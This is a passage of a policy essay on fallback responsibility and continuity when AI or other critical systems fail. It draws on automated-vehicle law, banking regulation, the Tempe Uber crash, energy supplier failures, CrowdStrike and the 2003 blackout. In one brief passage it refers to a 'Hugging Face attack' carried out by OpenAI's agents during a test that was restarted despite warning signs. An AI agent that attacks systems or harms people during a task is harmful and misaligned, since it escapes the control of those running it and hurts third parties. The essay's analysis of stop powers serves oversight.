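| The system has asked the user to take over, and the warning period is running | The vehicle | Still no |
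| The period has ended and the user has done nothing | The vehicle, which must deal with the situation safely | Yes, unless the offence results from the vehicle's failure to do so |
| The user has taken control | The user | Yes, except for an offence that results from what the vehicle did earlier, if the user has since driven with reasonable care |

The last row matters most for fairness. If a car drifts towards a cyclist and hands over control too late for a careful driver to avoid a collision, the driver does not commit the offence merely by holding the wheel when it happens.

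The act lets ministers license companies to oversee journeys in vehicles with nobody inside who can drive. A licensed company has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them, which makes it a fallback operator in almost the full sense. Using such a vehicle without a licensed operator overseeing the journey becomes a crime, with up to two years in prison, or life if it kills someone. No comparable law forbids a hospital to run an AI system when nobody is ready to take over from it.

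The act also separates compensation from blame. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, insurers pay injured people's claims under an earlier law, so victims need not wait for a court to decide who was at fault. A company whose vehicles break the rules can be fined and ordered to put things right. It is a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold information the government requires, unless the company can show it took all reasonable care.

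The rules may require each company to name a person responsible for that information. If the information is false or missing, this person commits the same offence as the company, unless they took every reasonable precaution. The company's own defence has no bearing on whether the named person is guilty, so in principle a careless employee could be convicted even if the company escapes conviction because it was careful. But the job is narrow enough for one person to do well, and nobody can be given it without their agreement.

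Most of this system was still being built in late 2026. In September, Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* described full implementation as still to come. The system is good evidence of how lawmakers can divide the fallback role, but there is no record yet of how that division works after a serious crash.

### A named manager in a bank

British banking has a longer record of holding named individuals responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to show which executives were responsible for what, and few senior bankers faced penalties. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. A senior manager needs the regulator's approval before starting the job, and the bank must submit a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must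 prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

The 2018 failure at the British bank TSB shows how this works when a bank depends on a technology supplier. In April of that year, TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform built and run by SABIS, a company owned by TSB's Spanish parent. The platform malfunctioned, many customers could not get into their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that SABIS was ready.

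Abarca was responsible for a system that another company had built, much as a deployer is when it uses a developer's model. He had accepted the role and had authority over the bank's technology. The regulator examined what he had done to prepare, rather than treating the malfunction as proof of his guilt. It punished the bank too. The case's weakness as a model for AI is that the fine came five years after the failure. The fine may have encouraged other managers to question their suppliers, but it did nothing for customers locked out of their accounts in 2018.

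There is some evidence that the regime changes behaviour. In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved how individuals behaved. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, so the figure deserves less weight than its size suggests. The regime also assigns responsibility only within each firm. If 20 banks used the same AI model to check payments for fraud, each would have a manager responsible for its own use of the model, but no manager would be responsible for the fact that all 20 depend on it.

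### The responsibility gap

All of these designs assume that somebody can fairly answer for what a machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in 2004, when he introduced the term "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its maker could not foresee, so the maker lacks the control that would justify blame. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

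Krook, a legal scholar, applies this to AI agents. The developer cannot predict what an agent will do for a particular user, and neither can the user who wrote the instructions. The agent is not a legal person. It may also hire people online to do parts of a task without telling them what the task is for, so they too may be innocent. A crime could then involve several people and companies, none of whom had the knowledge or intent that criminal law usually requires.

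Critics reply that the gap is overstated, because someone chose to deploy the machine. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on human choices, not on the complexity of the technology alone. A hospital that installs a system it knows is unpredictable can be held responsible for taking that risk, much as the owner of a dangerous animal can be held responsible for keeping it, even if the owner could not predict a particular bite.

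The Hugging Face attack supports this reply. OpenAI could not have predicted every step its agents took, but its staff restarted the test in July despite earlier warning signs. It is reasonable to hold the company responsible for that decision, even though nobody there intended or foresaw the attack.

Lawmakers can also close part of the gap with strict liability, which holds a party liable without proof that it intended harm or was careless. Krook proposes this for users where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where their systems cause public harm or systemic risk. Strict liability works well for compensation because victims don't have to prove who knew what. It is harder to defend for prison sentences because it can punish someone who took every sensible precaution.

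The reply about deployment is convincing for one system with an identifiable deployer, but much weaker for society-wide delegation. Each of the 20 hospitals chose its booking model and can answer for that choice. None of them decided that all 20 should depend on the same model. An inquiry could review every contract and find that each hospital had acted reasonably. There would still be no duty to manage the hospitals' combined dependence on the model, and blaming any one hospital more harshly would not create one.

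### The Tempe crash

When responsibility for a failure is unclear, the blame may fall on a human operator who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

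A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. A test car running Uber's self-driving software struck her as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Unlike a fallback-ready user, she was supposed to watch the road the whole time.

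The software detected Herzberg from roughly 100 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, according to *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, an account of the findings by the European road safety group ETSC. But it did not properly identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also deactivated the car's built-in emergency braking and prevented its own system from braking hard at once, relying instead on the operator, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

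The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It concluded that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The investigators also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

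Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge.

Visual Expert, a website about human factors, objects that the investigators accepted the evidence against Uber but still blamed Vasquez when they named the probable cause. Uber had designed a job that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car some months before the crash, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

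Still, Vasquez had more control than Elish's term suggests. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for looking at a phone, but it is much harder to justify prosecuting only her.

The British act would probably not have protected her. It covers users of authorised vehicles, and it treats a vehicle as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A safety operator in a test car is there to do that, so she would still have counted as the driver. The act applies only once a government has judged the technology ready, so it excludes the people who supervise the technology during testing, when it is least reliable.

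Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see a similar pattern in AI more widely. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they argue that current approaches to AI safety often shift responsibility onto front-line developers or the people who use the products. They studied disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argue that accidents usually come from several interacting causes, many of which someone in the organisation already knew about. Article 26 could also shift responsibility onto the overseer if a deployer, in breach of the article, gave its overseer too little time or support.

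### When naming a person is fair

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a test for such cases in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argued that people have meaningful control over a system only if it meets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracing" requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who:

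- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A person who satisfies only one part is a poor choice to blame. An engineer may know exactly how a model fails without knowing that a hospital uses it to assign ambulances. A hospital manager may have signed a form accepting responsibility with no way to learn how the model fails.

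Vasquez clearly satisfied the second part, because watching the road was her job. It is harder to establish how well she understood the software's limits. Uber's managers knew that the emergency braking was off, and could have found out that the software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. They could also have expected people to hold them responsible for a death. The managers therefore meet the test at least as clearly as Vasquez does. The test requires "at least one" person, so finding one who qualifies does not excuse the others.

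Tracing also has a gap, because someone may understand a system perfectly and still be unable to stop it. The rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability, covers this case. Suppose a company assigns one employee to approve 400 AI decisions an hour, which gives her nine seconds for each. She may understand the system, know that she is responsible and have the authority to reject any decision, but she does not have time to examine each one properly. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that reducing people to passive "button-clicking" encourages complacency and erodes their awareness of what is happening. Proposals to attach a named person to every AI decision would have to address this problem.

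Naming a person is therefore fair if they have accepted the role in advance, can understand the system, and have the authority, time and resources to act. Abarca came much closer to meeting these conditions than most AI overseers probably will. For the penalty to be fair, whoever imposes it must also judge what the person did with those resources, as the banking regulator has to.

### An operator or a scapegoat for the whole economy

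A government could give one official the legal duty to take over when AI fails across the economy. The best argument for this is that people with a duty ask for what they need to fulfil it. An official who would answer for a failure has a strong reason to find out which hospitals rely on the same AI model and to test whether they could manage without it. Without such an official, each ministry can assume that another has done this. Kroll and colleagues recommend dedicated senior roles for safety staff, even though they reject the idea that disasters have a single cause. Naming one official also solves the volunteer's dilemma, in which people hold back hoping that someone else will act, but only if that official is able to act.

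In late 2026, that person could do very little because they would have no complete inventory of AI use, little power over models hosted abroad, and no reserve of schedulers, dispatchers and fraud analysts to send where needed. An official appointed under these conditions would fail both the tracing test and the rule about authority and ability. The official would probably resign after the first large failure, but that would not provide schedulers for the 20 hospitals.

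Naming an official could even make failures more likely, because developers and deployers would know in advance that the public would blame the official, and could spend less on their own precautions. The British driving law limits this danger by keeping duties on the company as well as on the individual it names. Any economy-wide duty would need to do the same.

On the present evidence, an official responsible for every AI failure would be a scapegoat, but there is still a sound argument for naming one whose duty is small enough to carry out. The government could make that official responsible for keeping the inventory up to date, running regular exercises and reporting any region with too few trained staff to cope without a shared model. The law could judge the official by whether they had taken reasonable steps, as it judges a senior manager in a bank. It would then be fair to blame them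 for an inventory that was two years out of date, but not for every wrong appointment in 20 hospitals.

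## Who keeps a service running after its AI is switched off

Stopping an AI system and doing its work are separate jobs that usually need different people. An engineer can take just seconds to switch off the software that assigns a city's ambulances, but somebody then has to take the emergency calls and choose the crews, all night and perhaps for weeks. A continuity duty is a legal duty to keep a service running after its usual provider or system fails or an official stops it. None of the powers to stop AI systems imposes such a duty, although H.R. 9917 would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider backups.

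In their analysis of catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat society's capacity to monitor and interrupt AI and its capacity to recover afterwards as separate quantities, although the same institutions may support both. A country could become very good at switching AI off and still struggle to recover.

### Which services can stop safely

A self-driving car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping at the roadside, but ambulance dispatch has no such condition unless dispatchers are ready to take over. Many other services can stop safely only for a short time. Suppose an AI booking desk handles 1,000 requests a day for a hospital, and the remaining staff can handle 300. After five days without the desk, 3,500 requests will be waiting, some from patients with symptoms that need prompt attention.

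When the software that checks card payments for fraud is off, a bank can let every payment through, which helps thieves, or block every payment, which leaves honest customers unable to buy food. Engineers call these choices failing open and failing closed. The bank could also let small payments through and hold large ones, but someone has to design that arrangement beforehand.

A service can therefore stop safely only if

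time to resume the work by other means < time people can safely go without it

British financial regulators require banks and insurers to set an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable disruption to each important service. Since March 2025, these firms have also had to be able to stay within that limit during a severe but plausible disruption. Outside finance, deployers rarely have to set such a limit for their AI systems.

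Stopping a system only partly can give people more time to respond. Grid operators, for example, cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The lawyer Monique Bhargava, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), advises companies to plan for slowing an AI system down as well as turning it off. She reports that some companies already ask their AI suppliers for a contractual right to stop a system, but this right does not provide a replacement for the system.

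### Why an official may hesitate to order a stop

Consider an official who suspects that a widely used model is dangerous. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, H the harm the model would then do if it kept running, and D the damage from switching it off. If the official cares equally about both kinds of harm, a stop makes sense when

p × H > D

or, put differently, when p is greater than D/H. Take H to be $10 billion. While few organisations use the model, D might be $100 million, and a 1% suspicion is enough. Once hospitals, banks and emergency services rely on it, D might be $5 billion, and the official should wait for a probability above 50%. The evidence for that may arrive only after the harm has become irreversible.

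These figures are invented, and the model leaves out the official's fear of blame. Everyone can see the damage from a shutdown and who ordered it, but nobody can see a disaster that did not happen, so an official worried about blame would want even more certainty before acting. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 is weak evidence against this, because customers could still use older models and D was probably low. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that a sudden order could threaten a company's continuity unless it has a redundant system that can switch to another model at once. Such a backup lowers D, which makes an early shutdown easier to justify.

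Banking offers evidence that governments are less willing to shut down a service when many people depend on it. During the 2008 financial crisis, they mostly used public money to keep their largest failing banks open. Closing them would have cut off payments and credit for millions of people and firms that had done nothing wrong. Governments then planned how to close a bank while keeping its essential services going. The energy industry already had a simpler arrangement.

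### Energy's supplier of last resort

Households in Great Britain buy gas and electricity from companies that purchase energy wholesale and send out bills. Other companies own the pipes and wires. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the regulator, Ofgem, can appoint a "supplier of last resort" to take on its customers. The ordinary process has four main steps:

1. Ofgem learns that a supplier is failing and asks its competitors how many more customers they could serve, and on what terms.
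2. Ofgem chooses one and directs it to take over from a particular date. The duty to comply comes from condition 8 of every supplier's licence, as Ofgem's *Decision Letter* (2022) explains in the case of British Gas, which took on the customers of PFP Energy.
3. The customers' accounts move without any action on their part, and their supply continues. Households get back any credit they held with the old company, according to Ofgem's *SoLR Levy Offset Statutory Consultation* (2024).
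4. The new supplier claims its extra costs. The local network companies pay first and then recover the money through charges that reach everyone's energy bills.

This arrangement deals with the volunteer's dilemma because Ofgem looks for a willing supplier but can compel one if necessary. Each supplier accepts that possibility when it takes a licence, before anyone knows which company will fail.

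The process had its hardest test when wholesale gas prices rose nearly six-fold between February and December 2021. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022) counts 29 supplier failures from July 2021. Ofgem used the ordinary process to move 2.4 million customers, at an estimated cost of £2.7 billion, or about £1,100 each. Much of that cost came from new suppliers having to buy energy for these customers at crisis prices. Citizens Advice's *Market Meltdown* (2021) puts the bill at around £94 per customer nationwide.

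Bulb, which had about 1.6 million customers, was too large for the ordinary process because no competitor could easily buy that much extra energy at short notice. Ofgem's *Guidance on supplier of last resort and energy supply company administration orders* (2016) describes the alternative, in which Ofgem asks the government for consent to seek a special administration order from a court. Bulb entered special administration in November 2021. Administrators kept the company running with its own staff, and the government set aside £1.7 billion to fund it. Octopus Energy, a competitor, took over the customers in December 2022.

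Nobody lost power because a supplier failed, but protecting customers cost money. A separate account of the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* concludes that Ofgem's earlier approach to licensing and monitoring had increased the risk and cost of the failures. If everyone shares the cost of a rescue, a company has less reason to avoid needing one, so a continuity duty works best alongside close supervision. The new supplier also doesn't have to take on complaints about the old one, according to the Energy Ombudsman's *Supplier of Last Resort (SoLR)*. The same division would suit AI, because a replacement has enough to do without also dealing with its predecessor's mistakes.

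An energy supplier is much easier to replace than an AI system. A customer who changes energy supplier gets the same electricity through the same wires. A hospital that moves its booking desk to another developer's model must connect the new model to patient records, rewrite its instructions and check it for new kinds of error. The other developer also needs enough spare computing capacity. A government could require developers to serve one another's customers in an emergency, but those customers might wait weeks before they could safely use the replacement.

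### A bank that reopened on Monday

In bank resolution, authorities close or restructure a failing bank while protecting the services that the economy needs. EU law calls these services "critical functions", meaning activities whose loss would probably disrupt the real economy or financial stability, especially if nobody else could readily provide them. Authorities identify them in advance so that they can let shareholders lose their money without interrupting wage payments.

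On Thursday, March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American technology start-ups. California's banking regulator closed the bank the next morning and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge of what was left. The FDIC promised customers their insured money, up to $250,000 each, by Monday. But more than 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, and many start-ups needed that money to pay their staff.

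On Sunday, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect every depositor in full. On Monday, the FDIC opened a bridge bank, a temporary bank that holds a failed bank's business until a buyer is found. The bridge bank took over all the deposits and nearly all the assets. The FDIC offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their usual pay. First Citizens, another American bank, bought most of the business, and the branches opened under its ownership on March 27, 17 days after the closure.

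Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan just three months before it failed, and the authorities improvised their promise to uninsured depositors over a weekend. They could improvise because the FDIC already had the legal power to run a bank, an insurance fund to draw on and people who had closed banks before. The FDIC comfortably met four of the five conditions of the fallback role. The exception was awareness, because the run moved faster than supervisors had expected.

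Having a plan does not guarantee that anyone will use it. That same month, Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, a much larger bank, but on March 19 they instead arranged for its competitor UBS to buy it, with government support. Switzerland's finance minister said that resolution would have risked an international financial crisis, so the plan apparently had not reduced D far enough.

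A bridge institution would suit an AI developer that went bankrupt. An administrator could keep the engineers, computers and models, and hospitals would notice little change. It would be much less useful if the model itself were dangerous. The bridge bank replaced Silicon Valley Bank's owners and managers but kept the staff and systems that did the work. When an official stops a dangerous model, the system that did the work is no longer available, and its deployers may have let go of the staff who used to do that work years earlier.

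### Exit plans and critical suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have gone furthest in preparing for the loss of a technology supplier. The first annual review under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) found that third parties caused about a third of technology failures at EU financial firms (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier's possible failure (copy of the law published by Springlex, 2022). The firm must also have a tested plan for moving the work to another supplier or back in-house.

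In FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, the company Copla warns that a service can be legal to terminate and still be "operationally immovable". Copla has a commercial interest in the subject, but its point applies well to AI. A bank may be entitled to drop a fraud-checking model at a month's notice but have nobody left who can check payments without it.

DORA also puts suppliers that matter to the whole sector under direct EU oversight. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities chose these suppliers by using firms' registers of supplier contracts to judge how important each one was and how easily firms could replace it (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg. None is a stand-alone AI developer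 such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although some of the cloud companies also sell access to AI models.

Each designated company has a Lead Overseer, one of the three authorities. Under the law, as published on EUR-Lex, the overseer assesses the company's continuity and recovery plans, and whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere. It can recommend changes, including to contract terms that create a single point of failure. Before making a recommendation, it must give the company 30 days to show how the change would affect customers outside finance. The overseer therefore has to consider knock-on harm, which the AI stop powers mostly do not require.

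The overseer can fine a company for refusing to provide information, allow inspections or report on what it has done. The fine can be up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, charged every day for up to six months. The overseer cannot fine a company for openly declining to follow a recommendation. In that case, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of the service. This is another power to stop a service, and the firms would have to rely on their own exit plans.

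In Britain, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the financial regulators can make and enforce rules for them. A committee of MPs concluded in January 2026 that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on July 13 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

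By mid-November, the Treasury had designated major cloud providers but no stand-alone AI developer. The MPs welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Oversight covers only services that are systemically important to finance, so designating Google Cloud does not by itself bring every Google model under the rules.

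Designating OpenAI or Anthropic as critical third parties would probably make their services more reliable and give regulators better information, but it would not require anyone to replace them. EIN Presswire's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) includes the regulators' statement that each financial firm remains responsible for its own contingency planning.

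| Failure | Who keeps the service going | What obliges them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary British energy supplier | A competitor that Ofgem chooses | A condition in its licence | All energy customers |
| A very large British energy supplier | Administrators running the failed company | A court order | The government at first |
| An American bank | The FDIC, sometimes through a bridge bank | A duty to protect insured deposits; the bridge bank is optional | An insurance fund that banks pay into |
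| A technology supplier to EU finance | Each financial firm | The duty to have an exit strategy | Each firm |
| An AI system in most other sectors | Whoever the deployer can find | Usually only the deployer's existing duties to its own users | The deployer |

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, thousands of organisations needed their own contingency plans at the same time. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, had sent out a faulty update to its security software that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, and CrowdStrike's customers spent days recovering.

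Much of the recovery was manual. A technician had to start each affected machine in a special mode and delete one file, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. CrowdStrike published instructions, Microsoft released a repair tool and sent engineers to help, and government cybersecurity agencies passed on the guidance. None of them took charge of the overall recovery or decided whose machines came first. Each organisation relied on its own technicians and any contractors it could get.

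Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Other large American airlines recovered sooner, so the damage from the same fault depended on each airline's systems and preparation. In England, the outage disabled an appointment and records system that many family doctors used. The doctors went back to paper records and handwritten prescriptions, which worked because staff still knew how to see patients without the computer.

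Neither CrowdStrike nor Cloudflare is on the EU or British list of critical suppliers. On November 18, 2025, the day the EU published its list, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. A month earlier, a cloud outage had hit many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). An AI service can fail because of a company its users have never heard of, and two models from competing developers may fail together. A hospital that pays for one as a backup to the other should check whether they depend on the same suppliers.

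ChatGPT also had a long partial outage on June 10, 2025, after a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers. Public accounts of these incidents cover error rates and frustrated users in much more detail than how organisations kept working. There is little evidence in them that an AI outage in 2025 or 2026 has yet stopped an essential service for long. Backups may have worked, or few essential services may have depended fully on AI at the time. The evidence doesn't show which, and only working backups would be reassuring for an economy that depends more on AI.

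### One pool of clerks, counted a hundred times

Inspectors would also find it hard to detect the shortage of agency staff that the 20 hospitals sharing one model would face. In a larger invented example, 100 hospitals use AI for their bookings. Each plans to call 50 clerks from the same staffing agency if its system fails, and the agency has 500 clerks. An inspector visits the first hospital, sees the contract, confirms that the agency has far more than 50 clerks and approves the plan. The other 99 plans pass the same way.

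Together the hospitals expect 5,000 clerks. The agency can supply a tenth of that number, enough for ten hospitals.

How much this matters depends on whether the systems fail together. Suppose each hospital's system is down in 1% of weeks. If the hospitals use different systems that fail independently, about one hospital needs clerks in an average week. The chance that more than ten need them at once is below one in ten million, so the agency's promises are reasonable. If all the hospitals use the same model, and it fails everywhere in the same 1% of weeks, then about once every two years 90 hospitals will have no clerks. Each hospital's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a single hospital's plan doesn't show which case applies.

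A simple remedy would be for the agency to reserve clerks instead of promising them. It could reserve 50 each for only ten hospitals, so the other 90 would learn that they had no backup while there was still time to train one. But reserved clerks cost more, and a hospital that has passed its inspection has little reason to pay for them.

Someone has to look at all the plans together to find the problem. In EU finance, a committee of supervisors called the Oversight Forum must carry out a collective assessment of its findings on critical technology suppliers every year and promote ways to deal with concentration. But it looks mainly at technology suppliers, and a staffing agency isn't one. New guidelines from the European Banking Authority partly fill this gap. According to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026), they cover other kinds of supplier, require both firms and supervisors to monitor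 concentration, and aim to stop firms from becoming "empty shells" that have outsourced too much. But they apply to services that support a firm on a recurrent or ongoing basis, so a standby contract that a bank has never used might not count.

Hospitals are further from having such a check. In England, they assess their own emergency and continuity plans each year against national standards, and health officials review the results. This process can catch a hospital with no plan, but it does not appear to require anyone to add up how many clerks all the hospitals' plans expect from the same agency, or to check whether the hospitals would need them on the same day. The agency could work out the total from its contracts, but it earns a fee from each one, which may discourage it from doing so.

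## How power grids, airspace and stock markets assign emergency control

Nobody adds up how many clerks 100 hospitals expect to borrow from one staffing agency, but engineers on the North American power grid do the equivalent calculation for whole regions throughout the day. The grid, the national airspace and the stock market each have a person, an organisation or a rule that can step in when the whole system is in danger. They are also far larger than a single flight with its pilot in command, so they are a fairer comparison for an economy.

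### Who runs the grid

A power grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand at every moment. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts immediately to other lines. If that overloads one of them, it may fail too, and a small fault can cascade into a blackout across several states.

Two kinds of organisation work to prevent this. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in its own area. A reliability coordinator watches a much larger region that includes several operators. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, says coordinators have the highest level of authority for keeping the grid reliable. North America had 18 of them in 2004, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). One of them, MISO, covered more than a million square miles.

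Transmission operators' control-room staff must hold a certificate from NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the grid. In an emergency, they can order power stations to change their output. If that isn't enough, they can shed load (cut customers off) without asking the customers first. NERC's standards require a power station or local electricity company to carry out a transmission operator's instruction or report that it cannot.

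Operators also follow a planning rule called the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid always be able to survive the sudden loss of its most important single line or generator. After a failure, operators work out which further loss would do the most damage, and they have 30 minutes to make the grid safe against it.

The 20 hospitals that share one booking model would fail a test like this, because they would need 100 schedulers and the local agencies have 30.

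### The blackout of August 14, 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout started in northern Ohio, in the part of the grid run by the utility FirstEnergy.

Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the software that sounded alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. It couldn't signal its own failure, so the operators took the silence to mean that all was well. The computer that hosted the software failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. Each failure triggered an automatic page to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main machine by 3:08. The staff didn't tell the operators about the failures or ask them whether the alarms were working again.

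Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. None was carrying more power than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of that limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed that something was wrong. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 and again at 3:19 about a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator said he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes. At 3:42 one of the operators told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." A few minutes later, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

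At 4:05:57, a fourth major line overloaded and shut down, and after that nobody could have stopped the cascade. Within about six minutes, much of the northeastern grid had broken into separate pieces.

The task force used a computer model to test whether cutting off some customers, which FirstEnergy did not do, would have helped. It concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout, which cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much. Before 3:41, a cut of 500 to 1,000 megawatts would probably have saved the fourth line.

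MISO, the reliability coordinator for FirstEnergy, could not correct this. It used software to calculate the state of the whole regional grid, but the software had no live data on a line in another part of Ohio. When that line failed at 2:02, the software stopped giving usable results, and MISO could not fully identify FirstEnergy's problems until 4:04. MISO had received signals from FirstEnergy's equipment, but its staff had to look up which line each one referred to, and they missed the signals.

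### What FirstEnergy lacked

NERC's policies gave FirstEnergy's operators both the authority and the responsibility to cut customers off, and they did not do so largely because they did not know that they had to. Their supervisor recognised the danger about 90 minutes after the alarm failure, which left about 20 minutes to act. FirstEnergy's computers had been sending accurate data to MISO and American Electric Power all afternoon. As with OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026, several organisations each had part of the information and nobody combined it in time.

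MISO's authority was incomplete, however, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that gave MISO power over its members. The task force found that MISO should have issued orders anyway. That fairly describes MISO's duty, but an organisation that cannot monitor a utility's lines is unlikely to order that utility to black out part of a city.

FirstEnergy also lacked the means to cut demand quickly. It could disconnect few customers by remote control, and its plan for larger cuts, designed for energy shortages rather than sudden overloads, relied on calling staff out to operate switches. It had no automatic load shedding that could have saved the fourth line, and its operators had never trained on a simulator for a major disturbance. Even if the supervisor had ordered a cut of 1,500 megawatts at 3:45, it is doubtful that his staff could have completed it by 4:05. Even with better alarms,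 the control room might therefore have been unable to act in time.

### Mandatory standards

In 2003 NERC had no power to enforce its standards. The electricity industry had founded it in 1968, after an earlier blackout in the Northeast, and it relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. Experts investigated each major blackout that followed and recommended changes, yet the task force found that several causes of the 2003 blackout were strikingly similar to those of earlier blackouts. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for breaking them.

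In 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, under which NERC writes reliability standards and submits them to FERC for approval. A standard that NERC submitted in 2015 requires that each coordinator "shall act" to protect its area, directly or by instructing others. None of the official powers to stop AI systems includes such a duty.

Other standards deal with the weaknesses the blackout exposed. NERC made the coordinator responsible for the limits that matter to the wider grid, and each transmission operator responsible for the limits on its own system. In 2011, FERC approved standards meant to ensure that coordinators have the data they need and act on it promptly. NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, since revised, called for plans to shed load manually, and quickly enough to deal with the emergency.

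The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load (deliberately cut power to some customers) under approved guidelines. An operator who blacks out 100,000 homes to save the grid cannot prove afterwards that it would have failed. An official who stops a widely used AI model would need similar protection.

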